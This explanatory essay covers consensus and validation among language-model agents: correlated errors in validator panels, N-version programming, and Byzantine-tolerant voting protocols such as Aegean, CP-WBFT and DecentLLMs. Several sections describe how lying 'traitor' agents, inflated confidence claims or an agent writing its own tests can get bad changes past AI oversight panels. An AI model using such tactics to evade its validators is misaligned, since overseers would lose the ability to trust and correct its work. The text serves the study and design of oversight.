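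### What one shared cause does to seven votes

Suppose seven validators each wrongly approve 10% of bad changes, and a change needs five votes. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five are wrong together is

21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.018%.

Now suppose that a shared cause makes all seven validators err together 2% of the time, while each validator's overall error rate stays at 10%. In the other 98% of cases, each one errs independently with probability 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8.2%, and five or more err together about 0.007% of the time. The overall probability that five or more err together is 2% + 0.98 × 0.007%, or about 2.01%, more than a hundred times the figure for independent errors.

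Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the 2% of bad changes that all seven validators miss, so a better voting rule can hardly reduce it. Requiring all seven votes would still let that 2% through. If each validator also wrongly rejects 10% of good changes, independently of the others, requiring all seven votes would lower the share of good changes that pass from 97% to 48%.

Still, 2.01% is about a fifth of the 10% that a single validator would let through. A vote among partly similar agents is worth having, but someone who calculates its reliability from the individual error rates will be badly overconfident. (The Ethereum blockchain makes its penalties grow with the number of validators at fault around the same time, partly for this reason.)

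### Twenty-seven programs and a missile

Engineers debated the same question about ordinary software forty years ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority's output. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control was simpler, with two programs that disconnected the system if they disagreed. The calculations behind such designs assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

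*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

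Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Three or more programs failed in over half of these cases, and eight failed in two of them.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programs compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Even the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

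Knight and Leveson said that N-version programming might still work, but less well than had been calculated. Its proponents attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared failures.

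Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Of those, 27 never failed on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The 13 Pascal programs alone had 419 joint failures, compared with fewer than three expected.

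The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that covers them. The mistake appeared in programs written by different tools and in different languages.

Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and found that majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The groups that did fail had similar numbers of failures, with a maximum of 419 and an average, implied by the reported figures, of about 416. Voting removed nearly all the failures caused by individual bugs, including those of one program that had failed more than 10,000 times, but had almost no effect on failures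 from the shared bug. This experiment shows He and Yu's third result in practice, though with only one specification.

### How alike are the errors of language models?

Writing a program differs from judging one, but several groups have also measured how often models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 349 models on one collection of questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same answer, especially if they shared features such as a developer. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so progress in accuracy may not solve the problem.

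Outsiders can't always tell when models are related. A model from Google and one from the company Writer have no publicly stated connection, but they were both wrong on about 22% of one set of questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison is slightly unfair to voting, since a network doesn't always know in advance which member is best. But at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so agents that could recognise the right answer when one of them had it would have done far better than both the vote and the best single model.

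The usual advice is to mix models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this achieves with 15 open-weight models from five families, which judged whether simple claims were true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

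p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong 1% of the time if their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families, they are both wrong 4.2% of the time. At 0.26, the average across families, the figure is 3.3%. But if the model from the other family is wrong 15% of the time, both are wrong 4.3% of the time, slightly more often than the pair from the same family.

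These two correlations come from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. In pairs from the same family, both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims, compared with 8.9% in pairs from different families. With a different kind of probe, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for pairs from the same family. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models were paired mattered much more than whether they were related.

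A correlation of 0.26 is a concern for the ticket site, because in the example with seven validators and a shared cause, a correlation of only about 0.18 between any two validators was enough to raise the failure rate a hundredfold. The claims in this experiment were much simpler than changes to a website, so the exact figure may not apply to the ticket site. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a study by Kohli (2026) in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

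### Picking validators that differ

*Semantic Quorum Assurance*, also by He and Yu, is a design for choosing validators that are less likely to be wrong together. Each registered validator has a model family and a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, described in its instructions. When an agent proposes a change, a control system scores its risk by how much it affects, how hard it would be to undo, how sensitive the data are and how thin the evidence is. Riskier changes get more validators (two, four or seven in the prototype) and a stricter limit on the correlation between any two of them.

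The control system then fills the panel one validator at a time. It ranks the candidates by their authority in the subject, then by how much variety they would add, then by whether they fill a required role, and breaks ties with a pseudo-random number. It adds the highest-ranked candidate whose past errors don't correlate too strongly with those of any validator already on the panel. If it can't complete the panel, it rejects the change or refers it elsewhere.

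Each validator's approval counts in proportion to its authority and to a confidence score based on its record. Validators in critical roles can veto the change. Before the change takes effect, a separate gate repeats the selection of validators and checks that the votes come from exactly those selected, so that nobody can fill the panel with friendly validators.

He and Yu built a prototype and tested it themselves on scenarios generated from templates, such as deleting the only usable backup or opening a database to the public internet. In the main test, they ran 250 safe and 120 unsafe scenarios five times each.

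| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent checking its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel with a single model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The single-model panel approved slightly more unsafe changes than the lone agent, which fits the evidence on shared errors. But He and Yu gave that panel a small, fast model, while the diverse panel also included two leading ones, so some of the gap between 21.0% and 0.3% may come from better models. When the validators had different models but only generic roles, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8%. Telling each validator what to look for may therefore have helped as much as mixing the models.

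The 0.3% amounts to about two approvals in 600 runs. A hazard that makes up 1% of unsafe changes would have a 30% chance of not appearing among 120 scenarios. In a simulation that made the validators' failures fully correlated, the rate of unsafe approvals rose to 8.4%. When He and Yu published the results, they planned to release their code and data but had not yet done so. They did not test a live system.

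A more basic weakness is that the selection compares validators only in pairs. Suppose three validators are each wrong half the time and no two of them have correlated errors. If they were fully independent, all three would be wrong together one time in eight. But with the same pairwise figures, they could also all be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. He and Yu acknowledge that pairwise estimates can miss failures that involve three or more validators.

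The design is also not decentralised, since it relies on a trusted control system and gate. Each ticket agent could repeat the selection, because the same inputs always give the same panel, but the agents would first have to agree on the register, the risk score and the correlation estimates.

### Checks from outside the vote

If different models still share errors, the network has to get some of its assurance from elsewhere. Measuring how often a panel fails can provide some, but lower failure rates take more tests to establish. If a panel reviews 500 bad changes and approves none, this supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.6%. To support a rate below one in a million, the panel would have to reject about three million bad changes without a mistake. Butler and Finelli made this objection to N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of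 Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no feasible experiment can show that versions fail independently at the reliability that life-critical systems require.

Any such measurement also goes out of date, so He and Yu suggest repeating it every 30 days and whenever a model, prompt or data source changes. An attacker who knows which tasks the panel practised on can choose a different kind of task.

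An easier check is to look for contradictions, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both has made an error, and two models that both do so share an error. In the models' written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't expose the rest, where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. It would probably miss the error shared by the five ticket agents who approved C's change, since an agent that treats the site as using local time will also deny that it uses anything else.

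A test that runs the program can catch a consistent error if someone picks the right case. In the missile problem, for example, a circle of radius 5 covers the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. One test with these points and a permitted radius of 6 would expose every program that wrongly uses the larger circle, however many of them agree. Random testing is much less efficient here, because a fault that shows up in 419 cases out of a million has only about an 8% chance of appearing in 200 random tests.

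The check must not depend on the mistake it is meant to catch. If C writes the tests for its own change and takes the expected times from the outdated line in its instructions, the change will pass. The protocol of He and Yu gives every validator an identical package of evidence so that all the votes concern the same question, but an error in that package could mislead them all. If the package contains an old copy of the theatre's calendar, seven agents on seven unrelated models will all approve the wrong times unless at least one agent asks the theatre.

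## Can language-model agents reach agreement?

He and Yu assume that honest validators follow the protocol. This is safe to assume when ordinary software collects and counts the votes. But developers can also tell agents to discuss a question until they agree, and then the language models have to carry out the protocol themselves. Suppose the seven ticket agents need to restart their servers at the same hour tonight, and any hour will do. They could still fail to coordinate, for example because they keep changing their choices or stop before everyone has agreed.

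### Choosing a number together

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests language models on a task of this kind. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has to settle on one number. No agent gains more from one number than from another. In every round, each agent announces a number with a short justification, reads the other agents' announcements, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when at least two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

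All messages arrive on time and every agent hears every other, so a program of a few lines would win every game without traitors by having each agent announce its number, adopt the lowest one it hears, and vote to stop. The language models reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs without traitors. Berdoz and colleagues used two Qwen3 models. The one with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and the one with 8 billion in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%.

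Some of the prompts warned the agents that there might be traitors among them. The larger model succeeded in 59.1% of runs with this warning and 75.4% without it, and the agents took about half as long without it. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that merely mentioning possible traitors makes agreement harder. But the prompt without the warning also assured the agents that everyone was honest and told them to trust one another, so the 16-point gap is between a warning and a reassurance. We don't know how the agents would do if the prompt didn't mention traitors or honesty at all. Voting was also harder for the warned agents, because they had to judge whether the honest agents agreed without knowing which ones were honest.

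In a second experiment, eight honest agents with the larger model played with one to four traitors. The traitors could announce any number and argue for it, but they had to send the same message to everyone, so they couldn't use the trick that defeats three generals. Even one traitor sharply reduced the success rate. Most failures were timeouts, which are failures of liveness. The groups rarely violated safety by stopping on an invalid result.

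The stopping rule explains some of this. With one traitor among nine agents, the game needs six votes to stop, so two of the eight honest agents can hold out without preventing a decision. With three traitors it needs eight votes out of eleven, and with four it needs eight out of twelve. In both cases, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round if every traitor voted to continue. The traitors had instructions that voting to continue was usually best. PBFT can also need every honest vote when the faulty replicas stay silent, but an honest PBFT replica votes as soon as it has the right messages, whereas a language model may wait another round. Four traitors out of twelve also slightly exceeds the classical limit, which requires thirteen members to tolerate four.

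The experiment was small. Berdoz and colleagues tried only one strategy for the traitors and two fairly weak models from one family. They report 25 runs per setting, so a measured success rate of 50% could really be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. (Twelve settings with 25 runs each would also make 300 runs without traitors, not 600, so it is unclear how many runs lie behind each percentage.)

### Do stronger models agree more easily?

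No one seems to have repeated the number game with the strongest models of 2026. The large gap between the two Qwen models suggests that the 2026 models would do better, but related experiments have had mixed results.

*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) studied teams in which agents sometimes choose the same goal and each must work out on its own who should keep it. Agents agreed 96.6% and 99.0% of the time with two small Gemma 4 models, and more than 90% of the time with three other models. This is an easier problem than the number game, since 82% of the conflicts involved only two agents. Agreement also didn't guarantee good results. With two Llama models, teams took longer to finish than with a simple method that used no language model.

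*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested whether agents with a shared memory use it to coordinate when nobody tells them to. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 50 valid runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 2 of 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. The smaller models GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 coordinated in nearly every run, so the more capable model in a family doesn't always coordinate more.

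Claude Sonnet 5 did much better in an Anthropic experiment in which swarms of up to 80 agents built a computer game together. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 had agents that both worked on shared files and got most of their changes into the final program. Two older models left most of their changes unmerged, and the agents of the other two avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. It therefore seems risky to predict from one task how well a model will coordinate on another.

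Agents can also agree too easily. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also had private facts that together showed the other option was better. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. The groups went wrong because agents either didn't mention their private facts or didn't press them once the others seemed to agree.

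Pitre and colleagues analysed debates between agents and found that, in about 60% of those that ended with a wrong answer, the agents settled on an answer too early or followed the majority without checking its answer. In about a third, they treated agreement itself as evidence. A group therefore needs some way to tell when a majority is reliable enough to act on.

### Waiting for a majority that lasts

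*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a majority that forms too early. Three agents work on a maths problem whose answer is 13. They first answer 17, 17 and 13, so a majority vote would return 17. After the agents read one another's reasoning, the first agent finds its mistake, and the answers become 13, 17 and 13.

In PBFT this can't happen, because honest replicas never take back their votes. Language models revise their answers all the time, which is the point of letting them discuss a problem. Ruan and colleagues designed a protocol called Aegean that waits until a majority has survived further discussion:

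1. An elected leader sends the task to all agents and waits for answers from a majority of them.
2. The leader sends these answers and the reasoning behind them to everyone, and each agent writes a revised answer.
3. Once a majority has replied, the leader counts how many agents agree and sends out the new answers for another round.
4. When at least α agents have given the same answer in β consecutive rounds, the leader returns it.

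By default there are three agents, and both α and β are 2. In the example, 17 has a majority in the first round and 13 has one in the second, and this change restarts the count. If 13 keeps its majority in the third round, the leader returns 13. If the leader stops responding, the other agents elect a new one. The new leader collects the latest sets of answers from a majority of agents and continues from the most recent set.

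Aegean saves time by cancelling any work that can no longer affect the result, rather than waiting for the slowest agent. On AIME, a set of mathematics competition problems, the fastest of three models took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 370.6. Different models were slowest at different times, so excluding one in advance wouldn't solve this.

Ruan and colleagues compared Aegean with a system in which agents wait for everyone and debate for a fixed number of rounds. With commercial models, Aegean cut the average time from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds on school maths problems, and from 543.6 to 198.8 seconds on olympiad problems. Across all tests, it was between 1.2 and 20 times as fast, and its accuracy was never more than 2.5 percentage points lower. On the olympiad problems, Aegean was right 47% of the time, the slower system 49.5%, and the best single model 18%.

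On school maths, requiring the majority to last for two rounds, rather than accepting the first majority, raised accuracy from 85% to about 98%. Waiting for a third or fourth round took longer without improving accuracy. Requiring a larger majority did not help either. On olympiad problems with five agents, accuracy was about 43% whether three, four or five answers had to match.

Ruan and colleagues prove that Aegean eventually returns an answer, and that this answer is at least as good as the best initial answer from some majority of the agents. The second proof relies on the strong assumption that an agent that reads several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. If that were true, discussion could never lower the quality of the answers.

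To test the assumption, Ruan and colleagues let a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, exchange answers with a much weaker one, Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 3% to 54.4%, while DeepSeek's rose only from 70% to 72%. They take this as support. But Llama had read DeepSeek's answers, 70% of which were right, so it should have reached at least 70%. In at least 15% of cases, it saw a correct solution and still gave a wrong answer. Discussion helped on average, but the proof requires that it never do harm.

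Discussion can also make a group less accurate. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), populations of agents converged on confident belief in false claims for four of the eight models. A majority for a false claim would then last indefinitely. A stable majority is therefore good protection against agreement by coincidence, but not against errors that the agents all share or talk one another into.

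Aegean also tolerates only crash faults. With three agents and α = 2, a lying agent can get a wrong answer accepted if just one honest agent makes the same mistake. A lying leader could also alter the answers it passes on, and the protocol would not detect it. The ticket agents could use Aegean to decide when to end a discussion, but they would still need something like PBFT if F might be lying.

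### Weighting votes by confidence

It seems wasteful to give equal votes to agents that know the answer and agents that are guessing. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) weight each agent's vote by its confidence, a method they call confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance (CP-WBFT).

In the simpler version, each agent states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The other version uses a probe of the kind Gorbett and colleagues used, which reads the model's internal activity. The probe averages the activity in one middle layer over all the words of the answer, compresses the result from 4,096 numbers to 256, and passes these to a simple classifier. Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier on answers they had labelled right or wrong, so its output estimates how likely the answer is to be right.

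Each agent compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a more confident one. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, so one agent with a confidence of 0.9 outweighs six agents with 0.6. The number of supporters matters only in a tie.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with seven agents, six of which they call Byzantine. They used ten school maths problems and ten safety questions, which check whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous. They picked questions that strong models tended to get right and weak models wrong. The results below are for all seven agents connected to one another.

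| Task | Source of confidence | First answers right | Final answers right | Group decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Stated by the agent | 70.0% | 90.0% | 90% |
| Maths | Internal activity | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety | Stated by the agent | 25.7% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Safety | Internal activity | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |

The version that reads internal activity made the right group decision on every question, in every topology, but individual agents didn't always benefit. In a star with a faulty agent at its centre, only 28.6% of final answers were right, because most agents never received anything from the one that had the right answer. The version that uses stated confidence worked reasonably well on maths questions but badly on safety questions. In a tree, the share of right answers to the safety questions fell from 20.0% to 8.6%, presumably because weak agents were confident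 in their wrong answers.

### Why six faulty agents out of seven can be tolerable

Zheng and colleagues present their results as exceeding the limit of one third, with six "Byzantine" agents out of seven (85.7%), but those six were weaker models that answered as well as they could. In the runs with stated confidence, the one honest agent used GPT-4o mini and the other six used GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the runs with internal activity, the honest agent used Llama 3.1 and the others used Llama 3. None of the six colluded, lied about its confidence or sent different answers to different agents. In He and Yu's terms, they were honest members with epistemic faults.

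In the maths runs with stated confidence, between 59% and 70% of all first answers were right, depending on the topology. So even if the strong agent got everything right, the weak agents must have been right more than half the time.

The runs with internal activity are a harder test. In these runs, 14.3% of first answers were right, or one in seven, as we would expect if the strong agent was right on every question and the other six were always wrong. A majority vote would then have failed on every question, so the probe must have picked out the right answers.

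It could do this because agents can check whether an answer to a maths problem is right. Suppose one agent proposes the correct factors of a large number and six propose wrong ones. Every agent can multiply the proposed factors to find the correct answer, however many wrong proposals there are. Byzantine agreement was designed for values like a private clock reading or a commander's order, where nothing in the message shows whether it is true. The theory also has to cover the worst thing that the faulty members could do. A group with too many faulty members has no guarantee, but it may still succeed if they behave less badly.

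Six agents trying to defeat CP-WBFT could all back the same wrong answer and claim a confidence of 1. Internal activity is harder to fake than a stated confidence, but a trusted party has to read it from every agent, and companies that offer models over the internet generally don't give customers access to it. The probe is also less accurate than the table suggests. On larger sets of test answers, its best versions were right about 84–85% of the time for maths and 93–95% for safety, so a perfect score on ten selected questions is a poor guide to how often it would fail in practice.

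### With or without a leader

*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which the model that receives a user's question becomes the leader and sends its answer to the other models. They write their own answers and vote for the leader's unless they rate their own higher. The leader's answer needs more than two thirds of the total voting weight to pass each of two rounds, which resemble PBFT's prepare and commit steps. A model's weight depends on the quality of its answers and on a trust value, which reflects how likely it is to be malicious.

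Suppose A holds 30% of the weight, B holds 20%, and the other five agents hold 10% each. A and B can then pass an answer with the help of any two others. But if A and B are faulty, they hold half the weight and can block every answer, although they are only two of the seven agents. The one-third limit must therefore apply to the faulty agents' weight rather than their number. Luo and colleagues don't prove this more general result, since their proofs give every agent the same weight. The leader also assigns the weights, and it isn't clear what would stop a faulty leader from favouring other faulty agents.

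The evidence for the design is limited too. Luo and colleagues simulated the voting with trust values drawn from an assumed distribution. They measured security by how often the leader's answer received enough votes, which doesn't show whether the answer was good. They also asked fifteen volunteers to rate real answers. Their ratings were 20.5% higher for the weighted network than for a randomly chosen single model, and 8.8% higher than for a group without the protocol. But the same volunteers had already rated the models on the same questions, and those ratings determined the quality part of the weights. We would need a test with different raters and questions to know how much of the improvement holds beyond this group and these questions.

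Jo and Park (2025) give two objections to using leaders in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*. Several bad leaders in a row can cause long delays, especially when each attempt involves slow calls to language models. A vote may also accept a mediocre answer. If agent A knows the best answer but agent D is the leader, D's answer can pass because most of the other agents have worse ones.

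Jo and Park's system, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Each worker agent answers the question independently. A separate group of evaluators then scores every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or ignores the instructions. Each evaluator sends its scores to all the others, combines all the scores using the same method, and picks the answer with the highest combined score.

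DecentLLMs combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to a set of points. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. If five evaluators give an answer 0, 80, 85, 90 and 95 points, the average is 70 but the median is 85, so an evaluator who lies by giving zero has much less influence. Each evaluator gives five scores per answer, so DecentLLMs looks for a median point in five dimensions.

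On 100 difficult exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Voting on a leader's proposal gave 64 right answers with a two-thirds quorum and 50 with a simple majority. But Jo and Park calculated the voting scores without running real votes, and assumed that the leader always proposed a middling answer, such as the fifth-best of nine. The scores therefore show how bad an answer a vote might accept, not how bad it usually is. The evaluators, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also much stronger models than the workers, which had at most 27 billion parameters. Jo and Park don't report how well an evaluator would have done by answering the questions itself.

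Jo and Park also tested lying evaluators on a single question. Eight honest evaluators worked alongside a growing number of liars, who gave full marks to one bad answer and zero to all the others. DecentLLMs chose a correct answer with up to six liars but chose the bad one with seven, even though the honest evaluators were still the majority.

We can compare the geometric median with simpler methods using the honest evaluators' published scores. The eight honest evaluators gave the best answer a total of 710 points and the bad answer 181. Each liar adds 100 points to the bad answer and none to the best one, so an ordinary average would still have picked the best answer with five liars, but not with six. Taking the ordinary median of each answer's overall scores would have picked the best answer even with all seven liars, with a median of 66 points against 39 for the bad answer. The geometric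 median therefore had little advantage here, though one question isn't enough to show which method is best.

### Improvised agreement or a coded protocol

In the number game, the models themselves had to choose whose numbers to follow and when to stop. Aegean, CP-WBFT and the other voting designs use ordinary code for at least the vote counting. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested how much difference a small amount of code makes in a similar game.

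The groups had 15 honest agents, running on a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters, and various numbers of traitors. Some traitors tried to pull the others towards high numbers and some towards low ones. In half of the comparison, the agents saw all the numbers from the previous round. In the other half, a program first removed the highest and lowest numbers, as many from each end as there were traitors. The model still chose its own next number, but only from the remaining numbers.

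Without the filter, groups often failed to agree even when fewer than a third of the members were traitors, and more rounds didn't reliably help. With the filter, they agreed in nearly every run. In one setting with two traitors, the success rate rose from 10% to 100%.

The filter also helped groups without any traitors. When it always removed the six highest and six lowest numbers, these groups agreed in all ten runs, compared with six out of ten otherwise. With 15 agents, this leaves at most three numbers, all from the middle of the range, so the filter had largely determined the result before the models responded.

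Anand and Pappas point out that their traitors were easy to resist, since they pushed towards the extremes and didn't know about the filter. A cleverer traitor could propose numbers within the range of the honest agents' proposals. The method also works only if proposals can be ordered from lowest to highest. It could help the ticket agents choose an hour for the restart, but not decide whether C's change handles performance times correctly, because opinions about that have no such order.

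A program can check whether agents' opinions are similar enough to count as agreement. The protocol in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) extracts a verdict, a confidence level and a list of evidence from each agent's text. It commits to a decision only if the answers in a round meet a fixed condition. Otherwise it aborts, which protects safety but reduces liveness.

Code can also prevent agents from getting stuck. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language in which developers specify which agent sends what to which, with a proof that the agents will never all be waiting for one another. In one example, two models read a patient's notes and decide whether the patient has sepsis. They exchange verdicts and reasoning until they agree or reach a round limit. The proof covers the exchange of messages, but it can't guarantee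 that a call to a model will finish or that the diagnosis is right.

Fixed rules also have drawbacks. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* compared letting the models decide who should keep a goal with a rule that always gave it to the agent with the lowest number. The rule prevents disagreement but does not account for which agent is better placed to reach the goal. For every model tested, teams finished sooner when the models decided, by an average of 0.28 to 2.76 steps depending on the model. Failed trials totalled 9 when the models decided and 37 under the rule.

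This suggests giving the models the decisions that need judgement and leaving the rest to code. The ticket agents could read a proposed change, argue about it and each write "approve" or "reject". Code running PBFT would then count the votes, so no agent would have to judge whether the group had agreed. The group could still approve a bad change, but it would be much less likely to go 50 rounds without agreeing on a number.

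Language models can also help write the code. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes a system in which agents search for new consensus protocols. The models do this work before the network starts running, so engineers can test a protocol or try to prove it correct before any agent relies on it.

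## Can an agent filter out bad messages knowing only its neighbours?

In the number game, the filter that Anand and Pappas tested mostly filtered proposals from the whole group. Agents in a large network usually hear from only a few others and may not know who else belongs to it. Suppose the ticket agents can now each message only some of the others, but still need to maintain their shared estimate of how many customers are on the site. Each agent must decide which of its neighbours' numbers to use without knowing which neighbours are faulty.

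### Close enough instead of identical

An estimate like this doesn't have to be the same on every server. In *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986) studied approximate agreement on numbers, for uses such as synchronising clocks and combining sensor readings. The working members' final numbers must be within a chosen distance of one another. Each must also lie between the lowest and highest numbers that working members started with.

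Their method still requires every member to hear from every other. In each round, a member collects all the numbers, including its own, and discards the f lowest and the f highest. It then averages the smallest remaining number and every f-th one after it.

Suppose five honest ticket agents measure 880, 900, 910, 930 and 960 customers. Two liars each report 0 to A and 5,000 to B. A discards the two zeros along with 930 and 960, which leaves 880, 900 and 910. It averages the lowest and highest of these to get 895. B discards the two reports of 5,000 along with 880 and 900, and averages 910 and 960 to get 935.

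The honest agents started up to 80 apart, and A and B are now 40 apart. Dolev and colleagues proved that the spread at least halves in every round if n ≥ 3f + 1, so seven rounds would bring the honest estimates to within one customer of each other. The method also works in an asynchronous network, where no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact agreement. But the network must then have more than five times as many members as liars, so seven agents could tolerate only one liar.

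### Using only the neighbours' numbers

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, adapted this kind of filtering to members that hear only from their neighbours. Their rule has the unwieldy name Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, or W-MSR. Let F be the most faulty members that any one honest agent may have among its neighbours. (This F is a number, not the ticket agent of the same name.) In each round, an agent takes four steps:

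1. It collects its neighbours' numbers.
2. Of the numbers above its own, it drops the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Of the numbers below its own, it drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It averages the remaining numbers with its own. Some may count more than others, as long as none counts for almost nothing.

Suppose an agent has the value 5, its neighbours send 4, 5, 6 and 100, and F is 1. The agent drops 100 and 4, then averages 5, 5 and 6 to get 5.33. A plain average of all five numbers would be 24.

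If the neighbour that sent 100 is lying, no other lie would have moved the agent further. Any number above 6 gives 5.33, any number below 4 gives 4.67, and a number between 4 and 6 gives a result between those two.

A value higher than every honest one can get past the filter only if the agent has already dropped F others at least as high. That would take F + 1 faulty neighbours, and the agent has at most F. The same holds for values lower than every honest one. Honest agents' values therefore stay within their starting range, whatever the topology, though faulty agents can still influence where in that range those values end up.

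LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 members in which the best-connected member was faulty. With plain averaging, the faulty member pulled the others out of their original range and kept them from agreeing. When the others used W-MSR, they agreed on a value inside that range. They still did so when about half the links were missing in nine rounds out of ten, but it took longer.

W-MSR treats a lying agent and an agent with a broken counter the same way, so it also covers epistemic faults, as long as the designers count mistaken agents towards F. But if every agent's counter includes search-engine robots, all the honest agents' numbers are too high, and so is any number between them.

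### Why being well connected isn't enough

Agents that never changed their numbers would also stay in range. To be useful, the rule must also bring their numbers together, and whether it does depends on the network's topology.

W-MSR can get stuck even in a well-connected network with no faulty agents. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012) show this in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, using eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent can message the other three in its group and one agent in the other group. The network has 16 links and stays connected unless at least four agents fail.

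Suppose F is 1, and everyone in one group starts with 900 customers and everyone in the other with 1,000. An agent in the first group hears 900 three times and 1,000 once, so it drops the 1,000 and keeps its own value. Each agent in the second group likewise drops the 900, and the two groups stay 100 apart forever. Giving each agent a second neighbour in the other group solves the problem for F = 1 but not for F = 2, because each agent then drops both numbers from the other group.

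Filtering depends on some agent hearing from enough neighbours outside its own group. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups that share no members, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside it. In the example, each agent has only one neighbour outside its group of four, so the network is only 1-robust.

Five agents that can all message one another form a 3-robust network. If we pick any two non-overlapping groups of them, one group has at most two members, and each of those has at least three neighbours outside the group. We can add a sixth agent with links to any three of the five, and a seventh with links to any three of the six. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that adding a new agent with at least r links to an r-robust network keeps it r-robust, so the seven-agent network is also 3-robust.

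This network also has 16 links. It is easier to break up than the network of eight, because the seventh agent is cut off if its three neighbours fail. But W-MSR can tolerate a faulty neighbour in this network, while it may fail in the network of eight even with no faults.

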